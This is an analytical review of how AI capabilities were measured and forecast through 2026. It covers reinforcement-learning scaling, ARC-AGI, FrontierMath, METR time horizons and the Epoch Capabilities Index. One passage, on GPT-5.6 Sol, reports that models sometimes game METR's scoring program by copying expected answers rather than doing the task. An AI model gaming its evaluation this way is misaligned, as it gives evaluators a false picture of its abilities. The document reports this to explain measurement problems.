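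OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1 and released it four months after o1. In *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025), Epoch AI asked how long such growth could continue. At that rate, reinforcement learning compute would grow a thousandfold in a year, but only until it took up most of the training budget. After that, it could grow no faster than total training compute, which grows about fourfold a year.

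How much further developers could scale up reinforcement learning depended on how much compute they were already using for it, which few had disclosed. Epoch AI relied mainly on an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a model with scores similar to o1's, had used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning. This would have cost about $1 million, or 20% of what DeepSeek spent on pretraining. The largest training runs were using more than 10^26 FLOP in total. If reinforcement learning compute started at R1's level and grew tenfold every four months, it would catch up with that total in about 11 months, even if the total grew fourfold a year. Epoch AI therefore forecast that growth in reinforcement learning compute could slow within about a year, and that progress in reasoning models might slow too.

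If accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute, slowing from a thousandfold increase a year to a fourfold one would cut the yearly gain from this source by about 80%. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold steps, and a fourfold increase is 0.6 of a step.

Epoch AI was unsure about several parts of this argument. Developers might run out of suitable problems before they ran out of compute, or the training might not help much outside mathematics and programming. But better data and algorithms might have produced most of the gains so far, in which case progress could continue after compute growth slowed.

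### Ord's cost argument

Toby Ord was more pessimistic in November 2025. He compared the slopes of OpenAI's two charts for o1. Using 100 times as much compute on each answer raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, but using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. This estimate fits a later chart covering both o1 and o3, in which accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

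Ord also found the same pattern when comparing finished models. o3 was trained with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other tests, although its training compute was not public.

The table starts at the low level of the first reasoning models and shows how each tenfold increase changes the total cost of training if pretraining stays the same.

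| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining compute | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each step would add about 15 points on a test like the AIME while the score was in the middle of its range. xAI published a chart in July 2025 suggesting that its model Grok 4 had already reached the 100% row. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that one or two more jumps in reasoning ability were possible before the method became too expensive.

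Ord concluded that further gains would have to come mostly from letting models work longer on each answer. A developer pays for training once, but for longer answers every time someone uses the model. In one of Ord's examples, a reasoning model's chains of thought were about 30 times as long as the base model's answers, and the extra length accounted for most of the improvement.

Ord's most dramatic estimate is much less certain. He estimates that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which took 100 times as much pretraining compute. He combines the slopes from OpenAI's charts with two earlier estimates of how compute during use compares with training compute, one of them from research on board games. The result implies that tripling pretraining compute helps as much as increasing reinforcement learning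 compute 27-fold. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had judged that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. The two estimates cannot both be right for the same method and tasks, and neither rests on much data.

### What happened to the two forecasts in 2026

Reinforcement learning compute at least roughly caught up with pretraining compute, judging by Genewein and colleagues' account of post-training, which supports the first part of Epoch AI's forecast. Developers still do not publish how much reinforcement learning they use, so there is no direct measurement of how fast it has grown since.

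Epoch AI had considered a slowdown possible, but none has appeared in its index. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. This does not show that reinforcement learning kept delivering the same gains, because OpenAI's base models also began to improve much faster in early 2026, and the index cannot separate the two effects.

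The same difficulty makes Ord's forecast hard to test. He estimated the return on reinforcement learning with everything else held constant, but developers made other changes at the same time. His arithmetic on training costs still holds, but his expectation that better performance would mean ever more expensive answers has been less accurate. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 in November 2025 at $0.49 a puzzle. The December 2024 version of o3 cost about $26 a puzzle for the same score, so the price fell by a factor of about 50 in 11 months. A given model usually still does better when it uses more compute on an answer, but newer models need much less compute for the same result.

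### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize introduced a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. At least two people without special training had solved each puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Chollet had predicted that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of compute. The released version of o3 scored under 3% at the low and medium settings.

By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, the best result ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model. The best entry in that year's competition, which strictly limited computing costs, scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. OpenAI's own figure for September 2026 is 95%.

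ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games. Players receive no instructions and must find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. The Decoder reported that people could solve all the games, while every leading model scored below 1%. The best score was about 0.5%. Scores depend on whether a player completes the levels and how many actions it needs compared with people.

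In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the program that connects the model to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long records of earlier play. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results and total run cost for each level of reasoning effort.

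| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting made little difference. Astra gained far more from keeping its earlier reasoning than from thinking longer about each move. With the Standard harness, more effort generally raised scores, yet the run at maximum effort cost the least, likely because a model that understands a game early wastes fewer moves.

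OpenAI had already argued that the standard test underestimated its models. According to The Decoder, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that retaining the reasoning and condensing old records tripled the model's scores. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison required the same setup for every company, and it now publishes both kinds of result. It also revised five of its metrics for Astra after the launch, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

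The 62.7% score is the right one to compare with the 0.5% from March, because both come from a harness without features designed by the model's developer. The 99.9% score is a better guide to what a customer could get from Astra on games of this kind. Even a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is a very large gain for six months.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that can take a specialist days. When Epoch AI introduced it in July 2025, the best scores were around 5%. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports 6.3% for o4-mini and 0% for most other leading models. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% (cited in *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, Entrepreneur).

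Epoch AI had changed the test in between. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, which left 43. The standard score excludes two public problems, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the remaining 41.

The change affects high scores much more than low ones. A model that could solve only three problems would score about 6% on the old set and 7% on the new one. But if it had been impossible to match the old key on any of the 19 faulty problems, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old set.

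In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time, which together had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Some of the other problems were probably out of reach because the benchmark's own answers to them were wrong.

### What a saturated test shows about general ability

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that after Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might look back on the model as the point when AGI was created. ARC Prize called Astra's results a step change but did not accept them as proof of AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect, which is rarely true of work outside a test.

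Chollet proposed a more demanding criterion in 2024. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this standard, one saturated test proves little, because designers may still be able to create such tasks. ARC Prize did so in two new tests, and each time the best models' scores fell to a few percent or less.

However, the new tests have lasted less and less time. Models took four years to get from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 18 months, and Astra reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 within six months. This could mean that models are becoming better at unfamiliar tasks in general, or that developers have become quicker at training for each new kind of test. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on similar puzzles they create themselves.

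Results in other subjects help distinguish between these explanations. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives Astra an overall score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On mathematics alone, Astra scores 170, the highest of any model, but on software engineering it scores 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Astra's near-perfect result on Tier 4 therefore overstates its general lead over other models.

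Test designers are also running out of questions that experts can answer but AI cannot. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that new reasoning tests would have to give up at least one convenient feature of the old ones, such as being short, easy to grade or within the ability of human experts. Its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, announced in September, has 68 math problems that nobody had solved as of August. A computer can check any proof that a model submits.

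Mathematicians' papers provide evidence from outside the benchmarks. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI.

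## March 2025: measuring progress by the length of tasks

In March 2025 METR introduced the time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. This puts models released years apart on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the leading models' horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

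The resulting chart was unusually influential for a nonprofit with about 30 staff. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors searching the chart for signs that the boom was speeding up or tapering off.

### The tasks and the people who timed them

Kwa and colleagues combined three sets of tasks, 170 in all. They wrote 66 short ones, each a single step in a programmer's work that takes between 1 and 30 seconds, because models from before 2023 could do little else. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of mostly software problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours. The last seven came from RE-Bench and are machine learning research problems of eight hours each.

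| Time a person needs | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out the rules for converting data between two formats from examples, and write the program |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster |

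A program scores every task. Some results are a matter of degree, such as how much faster the trading program runs, so METR set a threshold based on human performance and counted anything above it as a success.

METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

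Each model then attempted each task about eight times, using a program that gave it tools. Models succeeded less often on tasks that took humans longer, and the logarithm of that time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate across tasks.

### Reading a horizon off the curve

For every model, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures. With t for the human time and p for the probability of success, their formula can take this form:

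p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit determines h and β. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which (t/h)^β equals one quarter.

On the original tasks, METR measured a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The odds of success fall from 4 to 1 to even as tasks get 10.7 times longer, so β = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58. A task that takes a person two working days (16 hours, or 960 minutes) is 3.3 times as long as the 50% horizon, so the odds against success are 3.3^0.58, or about 2 to 1. The model's success rate on the curve is therefore 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%, for tasks of that length.

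That curve is unusually flat. For the earlier models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons only 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% ones. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord considers a simpler rule, under which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. Under that rule, Opus 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes instead of 27, and would complete only 10% of 16-hour tasks. The model failed more often than that on short tasks, and according to the fitted curve it would fail less often on long ones.

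The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as the time a model can work without supervision. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The parts of a long task must also be connected. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

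### Why the doubling time depends on the starting year

The original study estimated the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The individual models' horizons are less certain than the doubling time, but their errors tend to be in the same direction. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the rate of growth would hardly change.

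Progress already appeared to be speeding up in the spring of 2025. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 143 days when they used only models from 2024. OpenAI's o3, released in April with a horizon of 110 minutes, was also clearly above the long-run trend.

In January 2026 METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) breaks these down into 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and 66 that take less than a minute. METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so its trend since 2019 combines their old results with the new ones. The doubling time for the whole period was 196 days on both the old and the new tasks, but it was much shorter when the trend started later.

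| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 21 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 14 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 10 months |

The three doubling times would be about the same if the horizon had followed a single exponential trend. The differences suggest that growth sped up around 2024, when developers began to train reasoning models, but the last row is based on the fewest models and the shortest period. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' compute.

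METR later found that it had misapplied regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme, in its curve fitting. Correcting this in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less, according to a note on modelling assumptions from METR (2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at one doubling every 89 days, so the acceleration remains largely intact.

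### The forecast one year later

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was the leading model when METR published its method, and it had a horizon of about 60 minutes. If horizons had doubled every seven months, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of a little over 3 hours. METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

The two models were tested on different sets of tasks, but that explains little of the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about an hour on both sets, and Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on the old set and 320 on the new one before the March correction.

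The uncertainty in the 12-hour estimate matters more. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours and concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could be a statistical artefact. Growth from 1 hour to 12 in a year means a doubling every 3.3 months, but the doubling time would be about 5 months at the low end of the interval and about 2 months at the high end. Even 5 hours is well above the forecast, so the seven-month trend was very probably too slow for that year, though it is unclear by how much. The 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues had calculated from the 2024 models would have predicted about 6 hours.

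The original study also projected when AI would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Its central estimate was mid-2029, but it allowed for 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster recent trend continued. Second Thoughts complained that many readers took the study as proof that AI would replace most workers within five years. Second Thoughts instead read the results as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, though this reading depended on the slower trend.

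### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and can be scored by a program, while much paid work has neither. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are so contrived that the chart gives almost no information about whether AI will replace human workers. He credits METR with listing the differences itself: its tasks involve no other people or AI agents, rarely limit resources such as money, and rarely punish a single mistake.

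Kwa and colleagues tested how much such differences matter by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or its environment kept changing. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. This is better evidence for the trend than for the horizon lengths. Even the messiest tasks, however, could be scored by a program.

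The failed attempts showed the same mixture of progress and weakness. The researchers read 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, while o1 did so in only two. However, o1, which was failing at harder tasks, gave up too early in half of its failures, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4.

METR has since found that models succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass its tests and still be too poorly written or documented to use. Horizons also vary between subjects. METR found similar exponential growth outside software, but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A 12-hour horizon on software tasks like METR's is therefore a poor guide to how a model would do at legal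 work, for example.

Critics of METR's chart can now also cite figures from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that the chart badly overstates what AI can do.

### Is 50% too low a bar?

Gary Marcus and others object to the 50% success rate. Most employers would soon dismiss someone who failed at half of all assignments, and checking the work also takes time.

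METR responds that a stricter standard changes the level but hardly affects the trend. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for the 50% horizon. METR publishes both but no 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks. The curve for Opus 4.5, for example, would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but a few faulty questions among the shortest tasks could change that figure completely.

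A 50% success rate is also an average over tasks, and the model's chance of success varies from one task to another. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learns which tasks the model can do will therefore get more reliable work from it than a 50% success rate.

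The human testers succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or 51%. Some had given up or run out of time, so this is not a clean measure of human ability, but a 50% success rate is closer to human performance on these tasks than it sounds.

### Who counts as a skilled human

Witkin also objects that METR based the human times on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The 286 successful attempts average about three or four for each of the longer tasks that METR timed, so one unusually fast or slow person can noticeably change a task's measured length.

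The testers were skilled but did not know the projects. METR compared them with its own staff on a few real changes to METR's software. The outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio applies, a task that METR rates at 12 hours might take someone who already knows the project between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. METR accepts this and recommends thinking of the horizon as the time a new employee or a freelancer would need.

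Mistakes in the human times affect the trend only if they vary with the length of the task. If every time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. The errors did vary with length on SWE-bench Verified, where the task lengths are engineers' estimates. Kwa and colleagues found these estimates too short for the easiest problems. Weaker models mostly solve easy problems, so their horizons came out too low and progress looked too fast. The doubling time on that benchmark was around 70 days, half the figure for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

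The time a task takes people may also be an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of the January 2026 set. They fitted a flexible curve for difficulty rather than assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose in a nearly straight line elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

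This could explain part of the acceleration. According to Lee, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024, so the leading models crossed the easy stretch between those dates. The later rise from 1 hour to 12 hours was entirely above that stretch.

### Too few long tasks

A forum post called *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between 1 and 4 hours, and that only 14 tasks in the original set fell in that range. It argues that 14 tasks are too few to support large conclusions about the arrival of AGI or about which company or country is ahead.

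One of the study's authors answered a similar criticism in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The author wrote that the time horizon is easy to interpret but uses data inefficiently, and that the team had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars. In a January 2026 note from METR (2026), one of the study's authors warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, but stood by the core results.

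Time Horizon 1.1 only partly addressed this. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for just five of them, and the other lengths are estimates.

### Why METR ran out of tasks

METR can estimate a model's 50% point only if its tasks include some that the model usually fails as well as some it usually completes. By February 2026, METR considered even the enlarged set nearly saturated (METR, 2026). Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of where its limit was. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee).

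Near the top of the range, small changes in the success rate change the horizon a lot. With the β of 0.58 from the Opus 4.5 example, a model that completes 60% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 32 hours. At 70% the horizon is 68 hours, and at 80% it is 171 hours. If the set had ten tasks of that length, solving one more would at least double the horizon.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". It also put a notice on the page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

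Cheating then made the problem worse. A model can sometimes get the scoring program to record a success without doing the task, for instance by finding and copying the expected answer. METR searches for this with keywords and other AI models, and several people review the suspicious attempts. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, was 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting them as successes rather than failures lengthens the horizon. The lowest and highest figures differed 25-fold, so the measure could no longer show whether the model was better or worse than Opus 4.6.

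### The tasks of November 2026

METR published results from new tasks on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

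Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to figures from The Information relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). These figures agree with the older measurements. Growth from 1 hour in February 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026 is 5.3 doublings in a little over 18 months, or one about every 3.5 months. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached only about 6 hours.

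If 40 hours is right, the forecast of a one-month horizon in mid-2029 was probably too late. A month of work is 167 hours, only about two more doublings away. Those doublings would take until spring 2027 at the recent pace, or late 2027 at the original one. This applies only to tasks that resemble METR's, and it is especially hard to establish how long people take to do such long tasks.

The models did much worse when the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI scaling myths*, told MIT Technology Review that this weakness did not surprise him and that he welcomed the more creative tests, Newsroom America reports. No program can quickly check the results of such work, so reinforcement learning is harder to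 apply to it, and METR's staff had to grade the proposed evaluations themselves.

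## August 2025 to early 2026: plateau, acceleration or S-curve

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and within days some commentators took it as a sign that AI had stopped improving much. Over the following months, researchers tested that impression statistically and reached different conclusions. Epoch AI found that progress had nearly doubled in speed in 2024, while a team at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's time horizons could already be past the midpoint of an S-curve.

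### The reception of GPT-5

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made the case for a plateau in The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), published five days after GPT-5's launch. His blog post about the article, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, describes GPT-5 as slightly better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others. More than 4,000 users signed a petition to get GPT-4o back. Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

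Newport attributed the large improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4 to developers scaling up pretraining. In his account, companies turned to post-training when scaling began to bring smaller gains. He compared this to souping up a car they had already built, and expected it to lead to better products but no more large leaps. Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies calling the 2025 models much more useful than the 2024 ones, despite their higher benchmark scores. Newport wrote that the views of critics like Marcus seemed increasingly moderate (quoted in onfocus, 2025).

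Sam Altman remained optimistic. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), a report from launch day, quotes him as saying "we see orders of magnitude more gains in front of us", although they would require enormous spending on compute.

GPT-5 was a poor test of whether making models larger still improved them, because OpenAI had very probably used less compute to train it than it used for GPT-4.5. Outsiders also knew little about how GPT-5 worked. According to speculation in an article from the University of Edinburgh, its reasoning version might just get more out of existing models by querying them repeatedly.

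### How small steps added up

GPT-4 came as one large jump, but by the time GPT-5 was released, users had already seen most of the improvement since GPT-4 in other models. Epoch AI lists every model between GPT-4 and GPT-5 that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 |
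| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |

GPT-5 was only 2.5 points ahead of o3-pro, which was two months old, but almost 24 points ahead of GPT-4. Eight of the ten steps were smaller than 3 points. An earlier edition of the index, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, puts InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, about 21 points below GPT-4. InstructGPT's score is very uncertain, with a range from 80 to 112, but the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was probably about as large as the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 that had impressed people in 2023.

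Many users may not have noticed even the last step. GPT-5 got its score of 150 at a high reasoning setting, but ChatGPT automatically sent ordinary questions to a faster model.

The index does not answer Marcus's complaint, however, because he was talking about usefulness and it is made up entirely of benchmark scores.

### Learning on the job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists had predicted, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics had. He attributed this gap between scores and usefulness to the models' inability to learn on the job.

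AI companies were paying other firms to build training environments in which models practise particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this work makes little sense if human-like AI is close, because a model that could learn the way people do would pick up Excel at work. If models will not be able to do that soon, AGI is not imminent.

He gives the example of a biologist who decides whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each small part of their job. Laboratories prepare their slides differently, and a typical job includes many such tasks that change from day to day.

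One objection Patel considers is that companies may need this specialised training only to build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for decades without success. He also doubts that the companies believe this, since an AI researcher would not need training in making consultants' slides.

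The other objection is that teaching a skill once, during training, is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it at work. Patel accepts this for common tools but replies that most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company. This answer is weaker because he concedes that companies might train models on common skills even if human-like learning were close. Their spending on training environments is therefore weaker evidence about the date of AGI than he suggests.

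Patel also rejects the idea that businesses are simply slow to adopt new technology. He argues that they hire people all the time, and that an AI that could do a skilled employee's work would be easier to bring in because it could read a company's files in minutes. He still expected AGI within a decade or two, and significant progress on learning at work by 2030. His argument is about which abilities matter, and it is compatible with steadily rising benchmark scores.

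### How the index puts different tests on one scale

Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind explained the method behind the ECI in December 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose work Google DeepMind funded, adapted item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. Their formula predicts the score of a model on a benchmark:

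score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, α is large, and scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

The formula lets researchers compare models that nobody has tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the easy test, which puts it 2 units above A. B scores 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 1 unit above B. Model C scores 73% on the hard test, which puts it 1 unit above that test's difficulty. C is therefore 4 units above A, a comparison that relies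 entirely on B's results.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty, or stretching the whole scale, would not change the predictions, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy language test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

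The calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute. Even so, the capabilities of the best models rose roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year.

A single number cannot describe everything a model does. On SWE-bench Verified, several Claude models did better than the formula predicted and a Gemini model did worse, while on GeoBench, an image test, the pattern reversed. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks yet, so estimates of those benchmarks' difficulty are uncertain and probably too high. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the results would be the same.

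### What one point means

Epoch AI rescales the capabilities for its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. In the paper, their capabilities are 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 points on the index.

How much a point adds to a test score depends on the benchmark. On WinoGrande, 10 more points would raise a model's score from 50% to about 60%, and the gain would be larger on a test with a steeper slope. Points cannot be converted into percentages of ability, so a model with 150 points is not 15% better than one with 130. The formula also determines whether 10 points represent as much progress near the bottom of the scale as near the top.

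Ho and colleagues looked for a more concrete meaning by comparing capability with METR's time horizons. The two were closely related, and the best fit, with the horizon in minutes, was:

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This implies the horizon doubles with every 4.5 points. For GPT-5, the formula gives about three hours, while METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Ho and colleagues used the same scale to estimate how fast algorithms improve. They measured how much capability rose with training compute within three families of Llama models, whose members differ mainly in compute. They attributed the rest of the improvement in the best models to better algorithms, and estimated that gain at a factor of about 6 a year. That figure is very uncertain, because the estimate was 4 using one family and 20 using another, and the full range ran from 1 to 50.

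### The break in 2024

To check whether progress had changed speed, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the best scores over time, one up to a breakpoint and one after it. The breakpoint that best fit the data was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which used data up to December 2025, found a 90% acceleration starting in the same month, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

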